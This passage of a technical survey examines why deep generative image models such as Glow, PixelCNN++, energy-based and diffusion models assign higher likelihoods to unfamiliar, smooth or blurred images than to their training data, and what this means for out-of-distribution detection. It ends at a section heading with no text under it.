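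As *PixelDefend* notes, the detector easily catches changes that lower an image's probability but not changes that raise it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) exploited this by optimizing images for both a wrong classification and a high PixelCNN likelihood. The resulting adversarial images had higher likelihoods than the originals. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) examined generative models as a defence against such attacks and concluded that likelihood-based modelling and robust classification may fundamentally conflict.

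Pope and colleagues also ran their search in reverse, starting from random noise images and raising their likelihood under Glow. With changes of at most eight grey levels, the noise images reached scores comparable to those of real photographs, 4.2 bits per dimension in one example.

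## Unfamiliar datasets that score above the training data

Density models also give surprising scores to unaltered pictures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, and found that it gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in the SVHN test set than to CIFAR-10 images. A Glow trained on the clothing images of FashionMNIST also gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to clothing. The table gives the average bits per dimension.

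| Glow trained on | Training images | New images, same source | Unfamiliar dataset | Constant image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 15.773 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 (black) | 8.686 |

SVHN images score on average 1.075 bits per dimension better than CIFAR-10 test images, or about 3,300 bits per image. That difference makes an SVHN image about 10^994 times as probable under the model as a CIFAR-10 test image. Overfitting can't explain this, because the CIFAR-10 training images score only 0.078 bits per dimension better than the test images. A few outliers don't explain it either, because the histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted toward higher likelihood. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. A plain grey square scores highest of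 all, with an ideal code length of only 226 bytes.

The effect disappears when the training dataset and the unfamiliar dataset are swapped. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, and one trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST images lower likelihoods than MNIST images. So SVHN scores higher than CIFAR-10 whichever of the two the model was trained on.

Comparing Glow models trained on each dataset helps explain why SVHN images score above CIFAR-10 images under a model trained on CIFAR-10. Encoding SVHN images takes 2.057 bits per dimension under a Glow trained on SVHN and 2.389 under one trained on CIFAR-10. The mismatch therefore adds 0.33 bits per dimension, the kind of increase a detector needs to flag unfamiliar images. But when each dataset has its own model, SVHN takes 1.41 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10, a difference about four times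 as large as the increase from the mismatch.

### Other models and other datasets

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same inversion with RealNVP, and with a PixelCNN and a VAE on both pairs of datasets. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) reproduced the PixelCNN results. *Multi-Resolution Continuous Normalizing Flows* (2021) reports that SVHN also scores above CIFAR-10 under flows that solve a differential equation instead of stacking coupling layers. SVHN seemed harder to detect with these flows than with Glow.

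This also happens with training sets other than CIFAR-10. SVHN scores above the training data under a Glow model trained on CelebA, and far above it under one trained on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, score modestly above the training data under the ImageNet model.

One attempted remedy was to train five Glows from different random starting points and average their likelihoods, but SVHN still scored higher. The average of five likelihoods is at least a fifth of the largest, so the ensemble's log-likelihood is at most log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits below that of the model that scores the image highest. Averaging therefore can't close a gap of thousands of bits that all five models share.

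*Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues, 2019) compared many datasets using models trained on CIFAR-10. It took low likelihood as the sign of an OOD image, and the resulting AUROCs depended heavily on the dataset.

| OOD dataset | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.010 | 0.013 |
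| Constant colours | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.526 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.599 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.624 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.642 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Detection succeeds completely for random noise, is somewhat better than guessing for the richer photographs, and fails almost completely for constant colours and for grey pictures on black backgrounds. The flow model and the autoregressive model agree closely, so a peculiarity of either architecture is unlikely to be the cause.

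### Energy-based models: a partial exception

An energy-based model is a network that outputs a single number for each image, the energy E(x), and defines the density as

p(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

In an energy-based model, the constant Z makes the total probability equal one. Nobody can compute Z, because it is an integral over all possible images, so these models don't provide bits per dimension in the usual way. But Z is the same for every image, so the energies are enough to rank images and calculate an AUROC. A common training method lowers the energy of training images and raises the energy of images the model generates.

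*Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019) reported that an energy-based model trained on CIFAR-10 usually gave SVHN images lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) reported slightly better results with JEM, which uses a classifier's outputs as energies and also learns from class labels. The table shows the AUROCs for SVHN.

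| Model | *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* | *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* |
|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.32 | – |
| Energy-based model of the first paper | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| JEM | – | 0.67 |

These are improvements, but a model with an AUROC of 0.67 still ranks one pair in three in the wrong order. The first energy-based model also scored only 0.48 on textures and 0.30 on constant images, so it too tends to rank plain colours above photographs.

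Other energy-based models show the usual inversion. In *Learning Energy-Based Models in High-Dimensional Spaces with Multi-scale Denoising Score Matching* (2019), a model trained on CIFAR-10 gives SVHN a lower energy, and hence a higher density, than its training data. In *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues trained energy-based models by three methods and found no consistent advantage over flows. They measured average precision, which is 50% for guessing and about 31% for a complete inversion when both datasets are the same size. On SVHN, Glow scored 32% and the three methods averaged 37%, 46% and 61%. The method with the best average, which resembles the training in the 2019 papers, also had a spread of 25 percentage points. Whether an energy-based model inverts the two datasets therefore seems to depend on the training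 method and perhaps on chance.

Even a correct ranking may not reflect a correct density. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, tested this with data whose density they could calculate. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true distribution, and trained an energy-based model and a PixelCNN++ on 80,000 of its samples. They then made outliers by setting half of each hidden code to zero. The VAE assigns these outliers higher densities than ordinary samples, so an accurate model should too.

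Both models did so on the whole, but the energy-based model understated the density of the outliers, so its scores for outliers and ordinary samples overlapped far more than the true scores did. The same error on photographs could lower SVHN's ranking and be mistaken for better outlier detection. The experiment doesn't prove that this happened in the 2019 papers, because the VAE's samples are not photographs and its densities are only lower bounds.

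Energy is still used as an OOD score. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) applies it to a large transformer whose training also aligns it with a pretrained vision network. The paper argues that this alignment alone does not explain the model's advantage over the diffusion-type models in its comparison. Still, results from a model trained with this alignment provide little evidence of how a density learned only from pixels would behave.

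### Random noise in larger and larger blocks

House numbers and animals differ in so many ways that it's hard to tell which difference matters. Serrà and colleagues therefore used images that depict nothing. They started with random noise at 32 × 32 pixels, replaced each square of k × k pixels with its average colour, and scored the result with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. They used k = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, so the images ranged from pure static to a single flat colour.

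The log-likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew, and PixelCNN++ behaved similarly. No image in the series is meaningfully more familiar to the model than the others, so recognisable content can't explain the rise. Serrà and colleagues conclude that an image's complexity strongly affects its likelihood, and they later use this finding to correct the score.

However, averaging also removes contrast. The average of k² independent values has a standard deviation k times smaller than a single value has. For noise spread evenly between 0 and 255, the standard deviation falls from 74 grey levels at k = 1 to 9 at k = 8 and 2.3 at k = 32. The images become simpler and greyer at the same time, and either change could raise the likelihood. Drawing each block's colour at random from the full range would have kept the contrast constant.

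### The variance explanation

Contrast is central to the explanation that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed. They approximate the log-likelihood near a point x₀ by a quadratic function:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + gᵀ(x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient at x₀ and H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. Suppose that CIFAR-10 and SVHN both have the mean x₀. Averaging over either dataset removes the linear term, since deviations from the mean cancel, and turns the quadratic term into ½ tr(HΣ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the dataset. Subtracting one average from the other leaves

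average over SVHN − average over CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ tr[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

If the log-likelihood curves downwards around the mean and SVHN varies less, both factors are negative, so the difference is positive. For example, under a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, data with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5 score 0.54 bits higher on average than data drawn from the Gaussian itself.

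To apply the formula, Nalisnick and colleagues used a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every image. They measured the variance of each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1 and summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. The sums for the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. With a standard Gaussian as the latent distribution, the predicted difference is

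½ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

where the α's depend on the trained weights. Squares are never negative, so the formula favours SVHN whatever the weights are. That would explain why neither an ensemble nor more training helped. It also fits the results on ImageNet, which has the largest variance of these datasets and scores below both SVHN and CIFAR-10 under its own model. Finally, pulling all colour values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

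The derivation treats the two datasets' means as equal, although they differ by up to 38 grey levels at some positions. It also ignores the strong correlations between neighbouring pixels and the dependence of Glow's learned shifts on the image. The greying experiment can't separate the effect of overall contrast from that of local smoothness, because halving the contrast also halves the difference between each pixel and its neighbour.

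### Slight noise reverses the order

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested the variance explanation directly by adding a little Gaussian noise to SVHN and scoring it with a Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The noise lowered SVHN's likelihoods below those of CIFAR-10. Under the variance explanation, SVHN should still have scored higher, because the noise raised its pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262.

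The paper gives the noise variance as 0.0064, but this is almost certainly the standard deviation. Independent noise adds its variance to the image's, so a noise variance of 0.0064 would have raised the total to about 0.0566. Such noise would also be plainly visible, with a standard deviation of 0.08, or 20 grey levels. A standard deviation of 0.0064 corresponds to a variance of 0.000041, which matches the reported change. The noise that reversed the order therefore had a standard deviation of only about 1.6 grey levels.

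In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) trained one Glow on CIFAR-10 and another on CelebA, then tested how well each detected SVHN images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.001 to 0.02. Both models detected the images poorly at the weakest noise, but the AUROC rose steadily as the noise increased and approached 1 above a standard deviation of about 0.01, which is 2.6 grey levels if colour values run from 0 to 1. This supports the smaller reading of Lu and colleagues' figure, since a reversal at 0.0064 falls within the range where detection improves. Kim and Yoon attribute the improvement to the entropy the noise adds.

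Both experiments compare noisy SVHN images with clean images from the training source. Li and Kluger's results show that noise of about one grey level also lowers the log-likelihood of CIFAR-10 images under a flow by roughly 1 bit per dimension, so the reversal might not hold if both datasets received the same noise. The reversal still shows that SVHN's advantage depends on very fine smoothness, which an overall measure of contrast barely captures.

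Lu and colleagues conclude that a second-order expansion around the mean is far too coarse for real images. Their test rules out the comparison of pixel variances, but it may not rule out the full formula, which includes correlations between pixels. A plain Gaussian model shows this, because its log-likelihood is exactly quadratic. Wang, Dai and colleagues fitted one with correlations to CIFAR-10, and it scored SVHN above CIFAR-10 even more consistently than the deep models did, with an AUROC of 0.02 for detecting SVHN.

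Pope and colleagues' formula for a linear flow also applies to this model. Adding noise with variance s² in every direction lowers the average score, in bits per dimension, by 0.72 s² times the average of 1/λ, where the λ's are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. With s = 1.6 grey levels, the drop exceeds 1 bit per dimension when the average of 1/λ exceeds about 0.54. A modest share of directions with very small variances is enough for that, and smooth photographs have many such directions. The noise can therefore cancel SVHN's lead while barely changing the total variance, which comes mostly from the few directions of large variation.

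### What a comparison of datasets leaves open

SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ in subject, layout, colour, contrast and sharpness, and in how people collected and shrank the images. An average score combines the effects of all these differences, so it can show that likelihood fails as a detector for this pair, but not which property is responsible or whether the model has learned anything about the subject.

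Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, found that SVHN's official test images are simpler than its training images. The FID between two random parts of the training set is 3.3, but between the training and test sets it is 16.7. For CIFAR-10, both comparisons give 5.2. A diffusion model and a VAE trained on SVHN gave the test images higher likelihoods than their own training images. This stopped when Xiao and colleagues mixed the two sets and split them again at random. The mismatch has little effect on classifiers, which may be why it went undetected for so long. The best-known experiments score the SVHN test images, so part of the likelihood gap they report may come from using the test set.

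Results can differ even for the same pair of datasets. For PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CelebA as the OOD data, Serrà and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.62, while Wang, Dai and colleagues report 0.88. The two groups may have cropped and resized the faces differently, which would matter because the score is so sensitive to fine detail.

Datasets that differ in little besides content are a better test of whether likelihoods track content. Wang, Dai and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with the CIFAR-100 classes that don't overlap with it, leaving out vehicles and all animals except insects. Both datasets come from the same larger collection of small photographs, so their fine detail should be similar. When used to tell the two apart, PixelCNN++ likelihoods gave an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing, although the pictures show entirely different things.

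## What the highest-scoring images look like

Ranking images within one test set removes differences in how the images were collected and downsampled. Some researchers have also searched beyond real photographs for the images to which a model assigns the highest density.

### Ranking one test set with several networks

Lu and colleagues scored the CIFAR-10 test images with several networks and sorted them from the highest estimated density to the lowest. The networks' scores are on different scales, so they compared only the orders, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other. For n images without ties,

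ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an image's two ranks. If two models rank four images the same way except that they swap the last two, Σ d² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

Two other rankings use no trained network. JPEG simplicity ranks images by compressed file size, smallest first. Gradient simplicity ranks them by how much neighbouring pixels differ in brightness, starting with the least difference.

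| Ranking by | JPEG simplicity | Gradient simplicity | Diffusion | iGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Diffusion | 0.76 | 0.49 | – | 0.75 |
| iGPT | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.75 | – |
| I-JEPA | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.49 |

iGPT is an autoregressive transformer. The diffusion ranking comes from Guth and colleagues' network, which learned from 64 × 64 ImageNet pictures. Lu and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR-10 images to fit it. Its correlation of 0.89 with PixelCNN++ is therefore between two networks with different training photographs, objectives and image sizes.

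The images with the highest likelihoods have smooth backgrounds and large even areas, while those with the lowest are full of texture and small detail. The same order appears within a single ImageNet class, eagles, so differences in subject can't produce it there. Clean, simple pictures of eagles score highest, and cluttered, textured scenes score lowest.

JPEG compression isn't trained on CIFAR-10, yet ranking the images by JPEG file size, smallest first, gives almost the same order as PixelCNN++. File size doesn't account for everything the networks share, though. Removing the part of each network's ranking that file size predicts linearly leaves a partial correlation of 0.73 between diffusion and PixelCNN++, 0.44 between diffusion and iGPT, and 0.31 between PixelCNN++ and iGPT. The gradient measure agrees with PixelCNN++ much less than file size does, perhaps because a strong but regular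 pattern has large differences between neighbouring pixels and is still easy to predict.

### Scores from networks that output no density

I-JEPA and DINOv2 are representation networks, which turn an image into a list of features for use in other tasks. I-JEPA learns to predict the features of hidden parts of an image from the visible parts, and DINOv2 learns to give matching features to different crops of one image. Neither outputs a probability. Lu and colleagues built a score for them by extending the change-of-variables formula for flows:

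score(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + Σ log σᵢ

Here f(x) is the feature vector, p₀ is a simple reference density such as a Gaussian, and the σᵢ are the nonzero singular values of the Jacobian of f. Each singular value is the factor by which the network stretches a small change to the image in one direction. For a flow, the sum is the volume term and the score is the exact log-density.

For other networks, the score may not correspond to any probability distribution. For example, a network that receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs only x₁ has one nonzero singular value, which is 1. Its score is therefore the log of a Gaussian density in x₁ and doesn't depend on x₂, so integrating that density over both inputs gives infinity instead of one. Representation networks also discard information about the image, so their scores can rank images but can't give code lengths in bits. Lu and colleagues therefore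 call the result a density estimator, not necessarily a normalized density.

I-JEPA's ranking agrees moderately with the others. DINOv2's ranking correlates at 0.42 with I-JEPA's but is nearly uncorrelated with those of diffusion (−0.05), PixelCNN++ (−0.07) and iGPT (−0.02). Lu and colleagues attribute this to enlarging 32 × 32 images for a network trained on much higher resolutions. On full-size ImageNet pictures, the rankings by DINOv2, I-JEPA and diffusion correlate at 0.54 to 0.57 with one another and at 0.51 to 0.66 with JPEG simplicity.

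This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because I-JEPA and the diffusion network also received enlarged images and kept the usual order. A direct test would be to shrink the ImageNet pictures to 32 × 32, enlarge them again and check whether DINOv2's ranking breaks down.

### How widely scores vary within one dataset

Guth and colleagues measured how far apart the scores are, which rank correlations don't show, for all 50,000 images of the 64 × 64 ImageNet test set, in greyscale. Their network's energy equals the negative log-density, and training fits two of its slopes. The slope with respect to the image must match how a good denoiser would move the image, and the slope with respect to the noise level must match how added noise spreads out the density. At very strong noise, the images are almost Gaussian and their entropy is known, which fixes the normalizing constant.

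The second slope matters because a denoiser learns little about the relative density of separate groups of images. Guth and colleagues tested this on a mixture of two 1,000-dimensional Gaussians with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Training on the first slope alone gave the wrong density, while training on both recovered the true one.

They report log-density in decibels per pixel, where 10 decibels is a factor of ten in density per pixel, or 3.32 bits. The last column below converts their values to bits per dimension, assuming the density is constant within each grey level.

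| Image | Decibels per pixel | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | −1.4 | 8.5 |
| Example from the bottom of the test set | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| Average over the test set | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| Example from the top of the test set | 37.0 | −4.3 |
| Constant mid-grey | 47.5 | −7.8 |

The test images' scores span 34.4 decibels per pixel, a density ratio of about 10^14,000. The highest-scoring images show small objects on blank, often white backgrounds, while the lowest-scoring images are full of dense texture. The distribution of scores has a long tail of high values and closely follows a Gumbel curve, which statisticians normally use for the largest of many random values. The distributions for CelebA and CIFAR-10 are similarly lopsided.

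The negative entries in the table can't be literal file lengths, because no file has a negative length. They arise because Guth and colleagues trained without dequantization, at noise levels down to a standard deviation of 0.008 grey levels. The network could therefore place narrow spikes of density on exact pixel values such as pure white, which dequantization is meant to prevent. The probability of an 8-bit image can't exceed one, and the example at the bottom has a probability of roughly 10^−8,840, so no 8-bit image can be more than about 10^8,840 times as probable as that one. The spread is still enormous, but a large part of the reported ratio comes from variation in density at scales finer than one grey level.

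A Gaussian model would give a far narrower range. In 4,096 dimensions, the log-density of its samples has a standard deviation of 0.05 decibels per pixel, compared with about 4 for the fitted Gumbel curve. The Gaussian's highest-density point is also only 0.72 bits per dimension above its average sample. Real images vary more because a neighbourhood that makes one pixel predictable also makes the next one predictable.

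Low-scoring images appear in the test set because there are so many possible ones. A high density doesn't mean that a kind of image is common, because the share of images in a region is its density multiplied by its volume. Guth and colleagues conclude that density and volume almost cancel. Suppose that 1% of photographs are smooth and 99% are textured, and that the textured ones spread twice as widely in each of 4,096 dimensions. If each group fills its region evenly, a smooth photograph has about 10^1,231 times the density of a textured one, although smooth photographs are 99 times rarer.

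Two simple statistics explain part of the order. Lowering an image's contrast raises its log-density. So does sparsity, which Guth and colleagues measure by splitting the image into wavelets, small wave patterns at several scales and positions, and computing

(Σ |c|)² / (n Σ c²)

over the n wavelet coefficients c. If a tenth of the coefficients have equal size and the rest are zero, the result is 0.1. Images with lower values score higher, and this one number captures a good part of the variation between images.

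### Searching for the most likely image

An ordinary diffusion sampler adds a little fresh noise after each denoising step. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, let a sampler run normally down to a chosen noise level, then left out the fresh noise and followed the equation

dy/ds = f(s) y − g(s)² ∇ log p_s(y)

to a clean image. This resembles the probability-flow equation, but the gradient term has its full weight instead of half. The aim is to reach the most probable of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. The exact equation for that path has another term, which contains third derivatives of the log-density and costs too much to compute for images. That term vanishes for Gaussian data. For photographs, the shortened equation finds images of very high density but not necessarily the highest.

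On CIFAR-10, Karczewski and colleagues compared the images their method found at several noise levels with 512 ordinary samples from the same starting points, and none of the ordinary samples had as high a likelihood. They then applied the method to published models of faces, churches and ImageNet pictures, where its images also scored above ordinary samples. Leaving out the fresh noise early, while the image is still very noisy, gives nearly blank images. Leaving it out at moderate noise gives flat, cartoon-like drawings, and leaving it out late gives blurred pictures.

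Karczewski and colleagues stress that the training data contain no cartoons. This claim is safest for the face and church datasets, since ImageNet has a class for comic books. The finding also doesn't depend on sampling failures. Ordinary samplers miss such images because the regions of highest density occupy almost no volume, which is the same reason Guth and colleagues give for real photographs. Karczewski and colleagues conclude that a good image generator must avoid the highest densities as well as the lowest.

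Guth and colleagues searched more directly, by changing the pixels of an image in the direction that raises its log-density. After 1,000 steps, most of the lower-scoring images were smoother, and one near the average had gained 8.2 decibels per pixel, or 2.7 bits per dimension. Images that already scored high didn't improve. Lowering the log-density instead made the images noisier and covered the simplest ones with regular geometric patterns.

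### Blurring real photographs

Blurring a photograph removes fine detail but keeps the subject and layout, so comparing the blurred version with the original shows how fine detail affects likelihood. Karczewski and colleagues applied six strengths of blur to 192 test images from FFHQ, a collection of portrait photographs, at 256 × 256 pixels. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more.

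They also report a 97% correlation between an image's log-likelihood and its information content, measured by PNG file size, with smaller files getting higher likelihoods. The 1,344 images behind that figure include 192 originals and 1,152 blurred copies. Blurring changes both file size and likelihood, so it can produce most of the correlation by itself. If blur strength accounted for 97% of the variance in each measure, the correlation could be 0.97 even if the two were unrelated among images with the same amount of blur. The 0.76 correlation that Lu and colleagues found for unaltered CIFAR-10 images is a better guide to ordinary photographs, although it comes from another dataset and uses JPEG file sizes.

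In *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021) obtained similar results with a diffusion model that also classifies images. The model computes an image's likelihood under each possible label and picks the label with the highest likelihood, which is correct for 95% of clean CIFAR-10 test images. They also tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains copies of the test images with many kinds of damage at increasing severity. Gaussian noise quickly lowered the likelihood, but blur, fog and JPEG compression raised it while making the classifier less accurate.

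Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the cause is the power spectrum of natural images, which describes how much of their variation is coarse and how much is fine. The amplitude of patterns in a photograph is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is their spatial frequency, so fine patterns are weak. In a Gaussian model with independent frequencies, the variance S(f) of patterns at frequency f replaces the eigenvalue λ in Pope and colleagues' formula, so added noise lowers the log-likelihood in proportion to 1/S(f). Because variance scales with the square of amplitude, patterns at sixteen times the frequency have 1/256 of the variance, and the same noise lowers the log-likelihood 256 times as much.

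Blurring an image raises its likelihood by reducing the number of bits needed to encode it. A pattern of strength c at frequency f contributes 0.72 c²/S(f) bits, apart from a constant, where S(f) is the average of c² at that frequency. Multiplying the pattern's strength by a factor a below one therefore removes 0.72 (1 − a²) bits on average, at any frequency. Blurring weakens fine patterns, and most of the independent patterns in an image are fine, so this reduction applies to many of them.

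The spectrum therefore explains the direction of both effects but not their size. In a Gaussian model, removing every pattern from a typical image raises the log-likelihood by only 0.72 bits per dimension, regardless of the spectrum. Guth and colleagues' search gained 2.7 bits per dimension for an image near the average. Their network must also be narrowing its predictions in smooth areas, as in the earlier examples with a small spread s.

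Mixtures of two photographs show that low contrast alone isn't enough for a high likelihood. A mixture has less contrast than the originals but contains the outlines of both. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged the log-likelihood along such mixtures for 500 pairs of CIFAR-10 images and found that it dips between the two originals. Guth and colleagues found a sharp drop for medium- and high-scoring images and a slight rise for densely textured ones. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* had reported that mixtures scored above both originals in its flow-based classifier, so the effect differs between models.

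### Do sharper images sometimes score higher?

Yu and colleagues report that their 2026 energy-based model gives higher density to sharper images and lower density to blurrier ones, which seems to contradict the results above. Their evidence is a single figure showing the highest- and lowest-scoring images from the 64 × 64 ImageNet test set. They describe the highest-scoring images as having sharper contours, and the lowest-scoring ones as having lower frequencies and regular geometric patterns. They did not measure sharpness, nor did they blur an image and score it again.

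They describe the result in their caption as consistent with Guth and colleagues, which may well be true for the high-scoring images. A small object on a white background has a crisp outline, but the picture is simple because almost all of it is blank. A picture full of foliage may look soft at 64 × 64 pixels but contain far more unpredictable detail. Ranking different photographs by density can therefore put those with sharp outlines at the top, even though blurring any one of them would raise its score further.

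The description of the low-scoring images is harder to reconcile, because dense texture consists of fine patterns, which are high frequencies rather than low ones. The caption may use "frequency" loosely, or the two models may rank such images differently. Yu and colleagues trained with a different objective and report 2.94 bits per dimension, against 3.36 for Guth and colleagues' model, so some difference in ranking would not be surprising. An error in the normalizing constant can't be responsible, because it doesn't affect rankings. A rank correlation between the two models, or the newer model's scores on a series of blurred images, would settle whether they conflict, but nobody has published either.

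Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026) found the usual result with another energy-based model in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*. They hid a central square of 45 × 45 pixels in a 64 × 64 image of a face, generated many fillings, and scored the completed images. The surroundings were the same each time, so the differences in score came almost entirely from the filling. Smoother fillings generally scored higher than more detailed ones.

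RED-Diff, a method that approximately searches for the most probable filling, produced pictures that scored higher than the real photograph. Pictures from Zilberstein and colleagues' own sampler scored close to the photograph. Across the faces they tested, RED-Diff's fillings were slightly closer to the hidden pixels on average, but its FID was worse, at 47.8 against 34.6 for the sampler. This comparison is more controlled than Yu and colleagues' figure, but it is not an independent check on Guth and colleagues, because the two papers share two authors and the training method extends the earlier one.

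### Whether the true density has the same order

Models that rank images in the same order may share the same errors, so their agreement doesn't show that the order is right. Guth and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate halves of ImageNet. When each network had 100,000 training images, the two gave nearly the same log-density to every image, so the scores depend little on which photographs were in the training set. But Guth and colleagues note that both networks could still be biased in the same way, which can't be checked on photographs because the true density is known only for artificial data.

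An artificial example shows how every model could rank images in the same wrong order. Suppose half of a dataset is static from a random-number generator with 2^20 possible starting values, and the other half is ordinary photographs. Specifying the starting value takes only 20 bits, so each static image is far more probable than almost any photograph. A network that doesn't learn the generator would treat the static as random and rank it last. Ranking the images by JPEG file size would also put the static last.

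A normalized model such as PixelCNN++ can only rarely overstate the probability of images from the true distribution by a large factor. As before, p is the true distribution and q is the model. The average of q(x)/p(x) over images drawn from p is at most one, because it equals the total probability q assigns to images that p can produce. The chance that q overstates the probability of an image drawn from p by k bits or more is therefore at most 2^−k. If the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images are fresh draws from p, the chance that the model overstates the probability of even one of them by 40 bits or more, or 0.013 bits per dimension, is below one in 100 million.

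A smooth test photograph with a high score is at least about as probable as PixelCNN++ indicates, but the model can understate the probability of a textured photograph by thousands of bits. Its average error on CIFAR-10, the KL divergence, is at least 0.55 bits per dimension. If most of that error falls on textured images, their true probabilities are closer to those of smooth images than the scores suggest, and some pairs may be in the wrong order. We can't tell from a ranking how the error is distributed. There is some reason to doubt the ranking, because Lu and colleagues obtained much the same order when they retrained several models on only the lowest-scoring tenth of the training images.

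The limit doesn't apply to blurred faces, cartoons or plain grey squares, because they aren't samples from the data distribution. Their true density could be zero, however high they score. Guth and colleagues say their training doesn't control the learned density away from the data, so using that density to detect unfamiliar images may be unreliable.

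## Which parts of a trained model produce the score

The log-likelihood of a flow or autoregressive model is a sum of many terms. Researchers have measured these terms separately to find which image statistics contribute most to the score.

### Coupling layers predict hidden pixels

In a coupling layer, the network that computes the shift μ and the width σ for a value x does not take x as input, so x is in effect a hidden pixel. A small σ raises the log-likelihood only where μ predicts x accurately. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) explain in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that an image gets a high likelihood whenever the layers can predict its hidden pixels, even if its content is unfamiliar.

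For a single layer, the gain is easy to work out. If r is the typical size of the error x − μ (its root mean square), the best choice is σ = r, and the value then adds on average

−log₂ r − 2.05 bits

to the log-likelihood. The first part belongs to the volume term and the constant to the latent term. Halving the error adds one bit, all of it in the volume term.

Kirichenko and colleagues displayed the shifts and widths inside trained RealNVP models as images. RealNVP usually hides pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Other layers split the image into four smaller copies, each containing every second pixel in both directions, and hide some of the copies, which also leaves neighbours visible. A small RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST predicted the hidden pixels of MNIST digits as easily as those of clothing, and the early layers of one trained on ImageNet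 did equally well on CelebA faces. The stretching was strongest in backgrounds and large patches of one colour, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black too.

The layers also get information from earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a three-layer RealNVP on FashionMNIST in which each layer hides the top or the bottom half of the picture. The first layer predicts the bottom half from the top badly. The second layer then predicts the top half from the bottom almost perfectly, and the third does the same for the bottom half. The second and third layers predict well even on MNIST digits, although a network trained only on clothing can't have learned how to complete half a digit. They conclude that the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half, and the second layer decodes it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation and suspect that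 it also happens with the usual masks.

However, co-adaptation doesn't by itself make an image more probable. Suppose the top half of an image is a single value with a standard deviation of 10, and the bottom half is an independent value with a standard deviation of 1. If the first layer adds the top value to the bottom one, the second layer can use the sum to predict the top value with an error of 1 instead of 10, which raises the log-likelihood by log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. But the bottom value now has a standard deviation of about 10, and the third layer has to shrink it by a factor of 10, which lowers the log-likelihood by the same 3.32 bits. A nearly perfect prediction inside one layer is therefore weak evidence of a high total likelihood. Predicting a pixel from its neighbours does raise the total, because the correlation between them is a property of the image.

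Another experiment shows that flows do learn something about content. Kirichenko and colleagues used a RealNVP trained on CelebA to map pictures to their latent points z. They replaced the part of z that corresponds to a central 10 × 10 pixel square with fresh Gaussian noise and mapped the result back to an image. The surroundings stayed almost the same and a face appeared in the square, even when the original picture was a house number or a CIFAR-10 photograph. But the flow's learned information about faces has little effect on its scores. With RealNVP trained on CelebA, the AUROC for detecting SVHN was only 0.06.

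### Latent term against volume term

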